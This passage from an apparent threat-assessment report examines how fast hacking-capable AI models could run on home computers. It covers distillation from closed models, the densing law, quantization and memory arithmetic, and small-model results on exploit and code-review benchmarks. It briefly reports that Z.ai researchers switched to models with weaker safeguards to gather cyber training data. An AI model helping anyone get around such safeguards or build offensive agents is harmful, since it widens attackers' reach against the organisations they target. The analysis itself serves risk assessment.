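The number of exchanges does not show how much a model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. In July, the US government accused Moonshot over Kimi K3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many people doubted distillation could account for the model's abilities.

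In February, Interconnects made the most detailed case for doubting how much distillation helped. It considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million between them, which it estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The team behind Olmo 3, a fully open US model, used about 20 billion tokens for the imitation stage of its training. Data on the Moonshot and MiniMax scale could improve a model meaningfully, but Interconnects did not consider it crucial, because the best models also need reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

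The argument about quantity is weaker now, because by July DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks was about 80 times the total that Interconnects had dismissed as too small. The argument about reinforcement learning still holds, since that method trains the student model on its own attempts, which a laboratory cannot buy from another company.

GLM-5.3's results are also evidence against the strongest version of the accusation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public could not use, yet GLM-5.3 came within a few successes of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Unless Anthropic missed an attempt, Z.ai did not achieve this by copying Mythos Preview's answers. It more likely started with solutions from other models and then improved GLM-5.3 further with reinforcement learning.

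Anthropic argues that distillation can spread cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about cyber. Its research found that a student model picks up the teacher's general reasoning, which helps it with other subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect. If it is large, filters that block hacking requests will not keep hacking skills out of a distilled model. But Z.ai's researchers switched from Fable to models with weaker safeguards, which suggests they thought cyber examples were worth collecting. Filters on one closed model therefore help only a little if another company sells a comparable model without them.

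Anthropic's new defences may soon provide a better test. EconoTimes cites early results from October in which they left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to collect. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on Claude, their next models should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably came too early to show this, and a laboratory can always switch to another US model. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). However, it differs from the other laboratories in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of distillation.

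On this evidence, distillation probably shortened the lag between closed and open-weight models, but nobody has measured by how much. Distillation from closed models is less important for the step to consumer hardware. Even if US companies stopped all copying from their closed models, developers of small models could still distill GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which no company can shut down.

### How quickly the required size falls

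Training methods, data and model designs keep improving, so reaching a fixed score takes fewer parameters each year. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this as capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

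The highest density at any time, ρ, follows the formula

ln ρ = A·t + B

where t is the date and A and B are constants fitted to the data. This describes exponential growth. The fit used 29 open-weight base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months, as Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, summarise it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At these rates, the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 or 12 each year.

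The time it takes for a model with N₂ parameters to match a larger one with N₁ is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(N₁/N₂). Going from GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters to 32 billion takes about 4.6 halvings, or 15 to 16 months. If that period starts in late August 2026, a 32-billion-parameter model would match GLM-5.3 around the end of 2027.

That date is only an illustration. The law describes base models on widely used benchmarks, while GLM-5.3's cyber skill came from post-training. A developer who trained a small model specifically to write exploits could match that skill sooner. The calculation also assumes that GLM-5.3 was among the densest models at release. If it used its parameters less efficiently than the best models, a smaller one could catch up sooner. The date could also be too early, because developers choose their training with popular benchmarks in mind, so density on those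 tests may rise faster than density on unfamiliar work.

### What small models lose

Rare knowledge is hardest to fit into a small model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested how many facts were known by 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Among models of the same size, it rose by less than 2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. If knowledge followed the densing law, that gain would have been about 15 points a year.

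The same fit predicts that a 32-billion-parameter model, however recent, would score about 20 points lower than one with 753 billion parameters. Newer models reason better than older ones of the same size because they use their parameters for reasoning more efficiently, but they do not store facts more efficiently. A small model may therefore learn how to approach an exploit without knowing much about the program it is attacking.

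This could matter especially for finding flaws, because in Irregular's tests GLM-5.3 often relied on memorized code. A model with far fewer parameters would probably remember less of that code, so its ability to find flaws may drop more than its general benchmark scores would suggest.

Some of the missing knowledge can come from outside the model. On *KaliBench*, Mistral-Small-3.2, a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters, wrote exactly the right command for 21 percent of requests in the unrestricted mode and for 80 percent when the test supplied hints. A gap this large suggests the model often lacked a fact it could have used, although the hints may have given away much of the answer. An agent with access to manuals or source code can look up such facts, but searching takes time and tokens, and the model first has to detect that a fact is missing.

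The evidence on long tasks is less direct. Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack, but reliability depends on more than model size. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, GLM-5.3 scored 42.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19.4, even though the two models are the same size. More practice might help a small model in the same way, up to some limit that can't be determined from these results.

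Small models may also do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on. Even GLM-5.2, a large model, had this problem on CAISI's private software test. A small student has less capacity for skills its developer did not select, and Interconnects notes that training on a particular teacher's output sometimes makes a student unexpectedly worse. A model trained mostly on puzzles and known flaws could therefore score well on CyberGym and still struggle with a company's private software.

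An attacker can work around some of these weaknesses by choosing targets that suit the model. If any of a thousand websites will do, the attacker needs a model that is good at exploiting one common kind of flaw, and narrow training may be enough for that. The missing knowledge and lower reliability matter much more when the target is a particular company, because the attacker has to deal with whatever software it runs.

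## Quantization, memory and speed

A small model trained for hacking has to fit in a home computer's memory and run fast enough to finish a task. Both depend on how many bits the computer uses to store each parameter. Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter, and quantization reduces this to 8, 4 or fewer. Models usually lose little ability at about 4 bits. Below that, they used to lose much of their ability on long tasks, but a method from November 2026 seems to have prevented this loss in one 27-billion-parameter model down to 2.5 bits.

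### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is approximately

M = N · b / 8 + T · c

Here N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits per parameter. T is the number of tokens in the context, the text the model can currently refer to, and c is the memory each of those tokens takes up in the KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that the model does not have to recalculate them each time it writes a new one.

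A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory for its parameters at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The context takes additional memory. Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* gives a figure of about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. At that rate, a context of 64,000 tokens would add about 4.6 GB, and the model's maximum of about 262,000 tokens would add about 18 GB, more than the 4-bit parameters need.

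The usual "4-bit" file for a 27-billion-parameter model is about 17 GB rather than 13.5 GB, mainly because it keeps some parts of the model at higher precision and stores scales, which the computer needs to turn the compressed numbers back into usable ones. A format from the company Mirai, for example, stores a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset for every 64 parameters, which adds 0.3 bits per parameter. In *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, Migdał lists the popular 4-bit file of the previous version at 17.1 GB and the 16-bit original at 54.7 GB, so the 4-bit file averages 5 bits per parameter. A 17 GB file fits on a 24 GB card with room for about 64,000 tokens of context.

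The table gives the memory for the parameters alone, without these additions:

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2.5 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 8.4 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB | 100 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB | 235 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 875 GB |

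At 2.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash would fit in a 128 GB computer. Quantization alone cannot make the two larger models small enough for consumer hardware and keep them useful. In its guide *Qwen3.8*, Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, offers a 397 GB version of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, or about 1.3 bits per parameter. At that rate, GLM-5.3 would take about 125 GB, leaving a 128 GB computer almost no memory for context. It would also be a poor copy of the original. When Unsloth tried its smallest format on another large model, the compressed version's most likely next token matched the original's only 66 percent of the time.

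### How rounding saves memory

Quantization replaces precise numbers with small whole numbers and a shared scale. For example, a block might contain four parameters: 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. Four bits can represent 16 values, and this example uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. Dividing the largest parameter by 7 gives a scale of 0.10. The computer divides each parameter by the scale, rounds the result and stores it. To use the parameter later, it multiplies the stored number by the scale.

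| Original | Divided by 0.10 | Stored | Restored | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.027. With 2 bits, the only available values would be −1, 0 and 1, with a scale of 0.70. The last three parameters would become zero, and the error would rise to 0.177.

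A single large parameter can make rounding less precise for the rest of its block. If the first parameter were 2.10, the 4-bit scale would be 0.30, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. Real formats limit this loss of precision by giving each small block, often 32 parameters, its own scale.

### From 4 bits to 2.5

Simple rounding treats each parameter separately, although errors in different parameters can cancel out. GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues presented in 2023, rounds parameters in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. If two parameters usually multiply similar inputs and rounding lowers one by 0.03, GPTQ raises the other by about 0.03 before rounding it. The method made it practical to compress models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in a few hours, without retraining them.

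Some parameters also matter more than others because they multiply larger inputs. AWQ, published in 2024, runs sample text through a model to find them. It enlarges these parameters before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor, which reduces the effect of rounding error without otherwise changing the result. This gave developers another quick way to make good 4-bit versions of new models.

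Mixed precision gives sensitive parts of a model more bits and the rest fewer. Researchers had developed the idea by 2021, and in 2025 Unsloth used it to shrink the large model DeepSeek-R1 to a version it labelled 1.58-bit. At first this worked well only on mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their parameters for each token, but the company later extended it to other designs. In 2025 Unsloth reported that the full DeepSeek V3.1 model scored 71.6 percent on Aider, a test of code editing, while compressed versions scored 69.7 percent at 4 bits, 68.4 at 3 bits, 65.8 at 2 bits and 55.7 at 1 bit.

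A developer can also simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learns parameters that still work after rounding. Google did this for Gemma 3 in 2025. In tests by Unsloth, the 4-bit version of the 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the 16-bit version scored 67.15 percent. A 4-bit model can therefore be almost as good as the original, at least on short questions. However, simulating the rounding requires further training, so most people who compress other companies' models use methods that need less computation.

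Storing parameters in fewer than 4 bits each required new methods. QuIP (2023) uses a reversible random rotation to mix parameters together, which spreads out unusually large values. From 2024, methods such as QuIP# and AQLM stored several parameters at once as an index into a table of patterns. In Unsloth's smallest format, for instance, an 8-bit index selects one of 256 patterns for eight parameters, which takes 1 bit per parameter, plus about 0.2 bits for scales.

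These formats are now close to a mathematical limit. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that the best 2-bit format has an average squared error of 0.069 on standard test data, where the theoretical minimum is 0.063. Further progress therefore has to come mainly from choosing which errors to avoid.

NariQ bases that choice on records of the full-precision model working as a coding agent. Earlier methods often used short passages of web text. Kim counted only errors on tokens the model itself had written, because an agent has to read the files and program output in the records but not reproduce them. NariQ gives more bits to the parts of the model whose errors most change its next-token probabilities, then adjusts the scales.

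The choice of sample text matters a lot at such low precision. An early 2-bit version that Kim adjusted using only coding sessions scored 77 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 98 percent for the full model. Adding general text raised the 2-bit score to 86 percent.

### How much quality models lose

Models lose very little performance when stored at 8 bits. CAISI evaluated an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 and checked it by reproducing Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Both tests consist of short questions, so the check is weaker evidence for long cyber tasks. But CAISI's cyber results for GLM-5.2 came from the 8-bit version, so they already include any loss from 8-bit storage.

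Quantizing to four bits also appears to reduce performance little on most tests. Migdał found that the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B matched the 16-bit version on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 10.7 GB version, at roughly 2 to 3 bits, scored noticeably lower and wrote about a quarter more tokens on the tasks both versions solved. At 1 bit, the model did no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions.

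A drop in quality is easy to miss when a model solves few tasks even before quantization. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four older coding models on 115 competition problems and found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits. But with one 4-bit method, the largest model's success rate fell from 13.9 to 10.7 percent, a loss of nearly a quarter of its successes. That drop could be chance, or a real loss that the test was too small to confirm.

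Quantization can hurt a model's performance on long tasks even when it barely affects short ones. One 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9 percent on AIME, within a point of the original. On DeepSWE, a test of 113 software engineering tasks, it solved 63 percent as many tasks as the original. A DeepSWE task takes about 150 tool calls on average, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. The test does not separate the effects of context length and number of steps, so either or both could explain the larger drop.

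Kim collected DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench results for many compressed versions of this model. The table gives each version's result as a percentage of what the full-precision model achieved in the same test setup:

| Bits per parameter | Other methods, DeepSWE | Other methods, Terminal-Bench | NariQ, DeepSWE | NariQ, Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 | 90% | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |
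| 3.5 | 85–88% | 93–101% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3.0 | 63% | 87% | 107% | 102% |
| 2.5 | 42–54% | 64–75% | 105% | 96% |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 32% | 69% | 75% | 84% |

The scores above 100 percent are probably noise. On DeepSWE, the full model solved 44 tasks and NariQ's 3-bit version solved 47, with one attempt at each. Kim tested his own method on a single model, and the results for the other methods come from Unsloth, which used different agent software. Even so, the gap at 3 bits and below is too large to be due to chance alone. If the result holds for other models, a 27-billion-parameter agent will fit in 8.4 GB plus memory for context, instead of 17 GB.

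Larger models may tolerate extreme compression better. Unsloth warns against using 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B as agents, because they repeat themselves and fail to call tools. But it reports that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which belongs to a family of much larger models, scored 65.8 percent on DeepSWE. Qwen3.8-27B scores much lower, even at full precision. On a 128 GB computer, a heavily compressed large model can therefore be a better choice than a small model at high precision.

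Compressed models also lose rare facts first. Migdał's *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly* tested 55 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B on trivia questions. Versions of 5 bits or more scored as well as the original, 3-bit versions did worse, and 2-bit versions did much worse. In cyber work, this loss would add to the disadvantage small models already have in recall of how particular programs work.

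### Measurements on cyber tasks

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports the only direct test of how quantization affects agents on cyber tasks. The study tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks. Each version had three attempts per task, so the highest possible score was 30.

| Model | Precision after quantization | Solved at 16 bits | Solved after quantization |
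| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 bits | 18 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 bits | 18 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8 bits | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 bits | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 bits | 21 | 21 |

Quantization to 4 bits did no measurable harm in this test, but the test could easily have missed some. Both 4-bit comparisons use Qwen3.5 models, which solved most of the six easier tasks. On the four harder tasks, each model succeeded in only 1 of 12 attempts at 16 bits, so a decline at 4 bits would be hard to detect.

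The 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B did better than the 16-bit original on hard tasks, with 8 successes to 4, and worse on easy ones, with 13 to 17. Part of the gain came from speed. It wrote 41.5 tokens per second to the original's 23.3, which let it finish two attempts that would have exceeded the two-hour limit at the original's speed. Some of its losses came from mishandled commands. On one task, it set no time limits on its test commands, and stuck commands ended two of its three attempts. The original set time limits on twenty of its test commands and continued when one got stuck.

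Older evidence on a simpler task is less encouraging. *LPASS* (2025) tested models that only classify code as vulnerable or safe, without running it. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent at 8 bits on one dataset, but by 22 percent at 4 bits on another. There seem to be no comparable measurements for exploit-writing or network attacks, or for cyber agents below 4 bits.

### Small losses over many steps

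Slight damage from quantization could matter on long tasks, because errors add up. If any error ends the attempt, a model that is 99 percent reliable at each step would complete all 32 steps of AISI's network 72 percent of the time, and one that is 98 percent reliable would do so 52 percent of the time. Over 150 steps, about the number of tool calls in a DeepSWE task, their success rates would fall to 22 and 5 percent.

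This difference matters much less when models correct their mistakes. If both corrected nine out of ten, they would finish all 32 steps 97 and 94 percent of the time, respectively.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in simulated customer service. Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7 percent of its telecom cases at 16 bits and 65.4 percent at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The final scores were similar because the test allows ten failed calls per case. Counting only cases completed with at most two failures widened the gap from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Quantization made an error that Gemma already made often more frequent, but it hardly affected Qwen3.6 models, which rarely made that error.

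This kind of damage may matter little when a model writes exploits against a private copy of the target, but it matters more on a live network, where failed commands can alert defenders. Better agent software can make up for some errors. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a small model's success rate stayed about the same from 8 down to 3 bits, but letting it retry badly formed steps raised its 8-bit success rate from 45 to 57 percent.

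### What limits speed

To write one token, a computer has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. With a single user, reading memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the upper limit on speed is roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. García-Carrasco and colleagues used an Nvidia workstation card that reads about 1,790 GB per second. A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 54 GB, so the limit is 33 tokens per second. At 8 bits it is 66. The measured speeds of 23.3 and 41.5 were about two-thirds of these limits.

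Further compression brings smaller gains because the processor also has to unpack the numbers. On the same type of card, NariQ's 10.1 GB version generated 89 tokens per second and its 6.8 GB version 112, both well below the limit set by bandwidth. With a context of 64,000 tokens, the speeds fell to 71 and 85, partly because the card also has to read the context store. On Migdał's MacBook, quantization hardly changed the speed.

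Mixture-of-experts models read only some of their parameters from memory for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion. Migdał's *Qwen3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* reports that it generated 93 tokens per second on a laptop, compared with 18 for the 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Both ran at 8 bits and took up more than 40 GB of memory. The mixture-of-experts model still needs all its parameters in memory because the next token may use a different set.

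Multi-token prediction can also raise the limit. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks the predictions together, so it can produce more than one token each time it reads its parameters. On the same laptop, this raised the 27-billion-parameter model's speed from 18 to 32 tokens per second.

A model that is too large for the graphics card can keep some parameters in the computer's ordinary memory, but this slows it down sharply. If the card's memory can be read at 1,000 GB per second and ordinary memory at 90 GB per second, a 17 GB model that fits on the card could generate up to 59 tokens per second. Moving a tenth of the model to ordinary memory would reduce that to 29, and moving half would reduce it to about 10. Mixture-of-experts models slow down less because they read fewer parameters per token. Reading parameters from disk is even slower than reading them from ordinary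 memory.

### How long a task takes at home

At 30 tokens per second, a home computer would take about 23 hours to generate 2.5 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt at a short task, and 39 days to generate the 100 million that AISI allows for a network attack. These figures greatly overstate the time for most tasks, because an agent reads far more tokens than it generates.

Each time an agent runs a command, its software sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the usual token count includes all of it again. The computer does not have to process the old part again if its results are still in the context store. It only has to read the new text and write a reply. The time is then roughly

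time = tokens written / writing speed + new tokens read / reading speed

A model reads text much faster than it writes it because the computer can process many input tokens at once. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports speeds of about 830 to 880 tokens per second for reading and 17 to 22 for writing on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of shared memory.

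On the harder CyberGym tasks, the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B used a median of 11.2 million tokens per attempt but wrote only about 150,000 of them. Writing these took about an hour at 41.5 tokens per second, and the median attempt lasted 73 minutes. Writing all 11.2 million at that speed would have taken about three days.

The table applies different shares to AISI's limits, at 30 tokens per second and without the time for reading new text or running commands:

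| Token limit | All written | 10% written | 1% written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 million | 23 hours | 2.3 hours | 14 minutes |
| 100 million | 39 days | 3.9 days | 9 hours |

Without stored context, the computer would also have to reread the other 99 million tokens of a network attack in the last column, which would add 32 hours at 850 tokens per second. A long attack may also need more memory than the computer has, and the agent then has to shorten its notes and process them again. Even so, running time alone does not rule out long attacks from a home computer. A patient attacker could wait a few days, although someone trying to exploit a new flaw before users install the fix might not have that long.

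### How much quantization shortens the lag

Quantization itself adds almost no delay. Unsloth had access to Qwen3.8 on the day of release, and people downloaded its compressed versions more than 5 million times in five days. When a small enough model gains a new skill, home users can almost immediately get a version that fits their computers.

The densing law can roughly convert saved memory into time. If the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every 3.3 months, shrinking a model from 54.7 to 17.1 GB saves as much memory as about five and a half months of progress in training. Shrinking it further to 8.4 GB, as NariQ does, is equivalent to about three more months.

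The measured lag already includes most of the benefit of quantization. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on one top gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in general ability. Its list includes models with 33 billion parameters, which need 66 GB at 16 bits and fit on a 32 GB card only after quantization. Subtracting another five months for 4-bit storage would count the same benefit twice.

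Better training has brought larger gains, and these are continuing. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 36 percent on graduate-level science questions in June 2024. By July 2025, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters scored 74 percent. Unsloth's guide lists DeepSWE scores for two 27-billion-parameter Alibaba models released in 2026, 13.3 percent for Qwen3.6 and 42.2 percent for Qwen3.8. On the harder CyberGym tasks, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 succeeded 1 time in 12 at 16 bits, and Qwen3.6 at the same size and precision succeeded 4 times in 12.

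GLM-5.3 has 28 times as many parameters as a model that now fits comfortably on a 24 GB card. Closing that gap takes almost five halvings. Storing parameters at 2.5 bits instead of 5 could provide one, and the rest would have to come from better small models.

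## What models on consumer hardware can do, and how far behind they are

On public tests of general ability, the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card are about five to eight months behind closed models. How far they lag on cyber skills is less certain, because few testers have given small models and closed models the same tasks. Small models find simple flaws in web applications about as often as far larger models do, but they find fewer serious ones. No small model is known to match Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

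### The general baseline

The usual estimate for consumer hardware comes from Epoch AI's August 2025 study, which found that models small enough for one gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The study used four measures:

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
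| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two models' answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

None of these measures tests cyber skills. They also overlap, because the Intelligence Index included both sets of questions at the time.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best closed models' scores over time and another to the best small models' scores. The lag is the average distance between the two lines. On LM Arena, this average seems to overstate the recent lag, because small models gained 125 points a year while the best closed models gained 80. In July 2025, a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1,382 there. This was less than eight months after OpenAI's o1 became the first closed model in Epoch AI's data to pass that score, so the latest lag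 was well below the 12.4-month average.

On the science questions, comparing the dates when models reached similar scores gives almost the same lag as the lines. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent in July 2025, 222 days (7.3 months) after o1 scored 75 percent.

Epoch AI also had to decide which models fit on a gaming card. It assumed about 4 bits per parameter, a context of 8,000 tokens and some memory for the software that runs the model. A 24 GB card holds about 22.4 gibibytes (GiB), a slightly larger unit, and a model with 27 billion parameters just fits:

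13.6 GiB for parameters + 6.6 GiB for context + 2.0 GiB for software = 22.2 GiB

The study's limits were 28 billion parameters for a 24 GB card and 40 billion for a 32 GB card, based only on whether a model would fit in memory. The scores came from developers and other testers, not from runs on gaming cards, so they may not reflect some of the performance lost to quantization.

A context of 8,000 tokens is also too short for most hacking agents, which have to keep track of many commands and their output. Epoch AI estimated that 20,000 tokens would need about 15 GiB of memory, so a 27-billion-parameter model would not have fit on a 24 GB card with that much context. Newer models largely avoid this problem. Qwen3.8-27B needs about 2.3 GB for 32,000 tokens, roughly a twelfth of what the study's assumptions imply.

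Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer than the measured lag, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. It does not estimate how much longer. For open-weight models of all sizes, *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If small models follow the same pattern, their lag on unfamiliar tasks could be close to a year or more.

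### The same comparison in 2026

Epoch AI had not published a new version of the study by late November 2026, but the Intelligence Index allows a rough update. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5-27B scored 42, matching GPT-5 at medium reasoning, and that Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the lag was at most about eight months, unless an older closed model reached those scores first.

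Although their scores are equal, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5 have very different strengths. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which penalizes made-up answers, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. On tasks that require using tools over many steps, the small model scored 55 and GPT-5 scored 46. This fits the evidence that small models can learn methods more easily than they can store facts.

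The next large gain came on 14 August, when Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it scored only one point below GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model. By yaroslavvb's calculation in June, the first closed model to match GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.4, from early March. Qwen3.8-27B was therefore at least five months behind closed models, and further behind if an earlier one had already reached its slightly lower score.

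These results don't clearly show a change in the general lag since 2025, when it averaged 6.3 months on this index. The gap between small and large open-weight models has changed more. In April, the best closed models scored 57, the best open-weight model scored 51 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 42, so most of the 15-point gap was between the large and small open-weight models. In August, Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2, which had been released 59 days earlier.

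The densing law predicts a much longer wait, about 16 months, for a model this much smaller. GLM-5.2 may use its parameters inefficiently, or the index may reward skills that post-training can easily give a small model. Qubrid's *Qwen3.8-27B benchmarks* gives some support to the second explanation. Qwen3.8-27B beats Qwen3.7-Plus, a closed model from the same company, on most programming and tool-use tests, but trails it on two tests of advanced knowledge.

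Artificial Analysis has since replaced the index with a harder version, on which Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 instead of 52. The score also depends on how long the model reasons. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists scores of 20 at the highest reasoning setting, 16 at the low setting and 10 with reasoning turned off, which a home user might do to save time.

Newer small models are already slightly better than Qwen3.8-27B in general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking of open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, puts Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini ahead of it on the company's Progress Index. Most of the evidence on cyber capabilities concerns older models, so it may understate what a home computer could do by December 2026.

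### What counts as running a model at home

People often call a model local because it is small enough to run on a home computer, even when it was tested on a server. A server can run the model at full precision, faster and with more memory for context. Testing a quantized copy on the same server shows the effect of compression, but not whether a home computer is fast enough. Only a test on a consumer machine shows the combined effect of compression, limited memory and lower speed.

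Three security companies have published tests of small models. SRLabs, a consultancy that sells security reviews, ran models on a laptop for *Beyond Fable* (Nohl). TrustedSec, which sells penetration tests (attacks that specialists carry out on a client's systems with permission), published *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026). MindFort, which sells penetration tests carried out by AI agents, published *How Good Is Qwen 3.8 For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026).

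The table compares their conditions with those of the academic CyberGym study by García-Carrasco and colleagues:

| Test | Model | Hardware | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten CyberGym tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | Workstation card | 16 |
| Ten CyberGym tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | Workstation card | 8 |
| Nohl's code review | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MacBook with 32 GB | Not stated, but below 8 |
| McGrath's web attacks | Six models | Local server | Not stated |
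| Veiseh's web attacks | Qwen3.8-27B | One local graphics card | Not stated |

Only the laptop result clearly comes from a consumer machine. The model must have been stored at fewer than 8 bits per parameter, because 35 billion parameters at 8 bits would take 35 GB, more than the laptop's memory. MindFort's card may have been a gaming card, in which case the model must have been quantized to fit.

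Precision seems a less serious problem than the missing comparisons, since the two versions in the CyberGym study did equally well overall. The study did not run a closed model on the same ten tasks, so its results do not show how far the two versions lag behind closed models.

### Reviewing code on a laptop

SRLabs wanted to know whether clients who refuse to send their source code to a cloud service could get a comparable review from a local model. Nohl compared four models on two web applications, a finance dashboard with about 150 source files and a voting site with about 85. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 ran in the cloud, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B ran on the MacBook.

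All four models followed the same 600-line review procedure, which included ordinary scanning tools. For the local models, Claude divided the review into six smaller tasks, each with exact file names and instructions. Claude saw the list of files and the application's general structure, but not the source code.

| Model | Finance dashboard, one prompt | Finance dashboard, several prompts | Voting site, several prompts |
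| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 28 | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Not tested | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 17 | Not tested |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reported at least as many flaws as the cloud models in both applications. It finished each review in under 90 minutes without human help. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Alibaba released the Qwen model in April, so the lag appears to be only two to three months.

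However, the counts include unconfirmed findings, so a model could do well by reporting more false alarms. Penetration testers and a development team judged the quality of the findings, but Nohl does not give a confirmed count for each model. He cautions that equal numbers of findings do not mean equal ability.

The small model also rated the severity of flaws unreliably. It rated 20 of its 49 findings on the finance dashboard as high or critical, while Opus 4.6 rated 11 of 43 that way. On the voting site, it gave a low rating to a flaw that let people see ballot results without logging in, which GLM-5 rated critical. The small model also rated the one-time login codes secure three times, although GLM-5 had found real problems with them.

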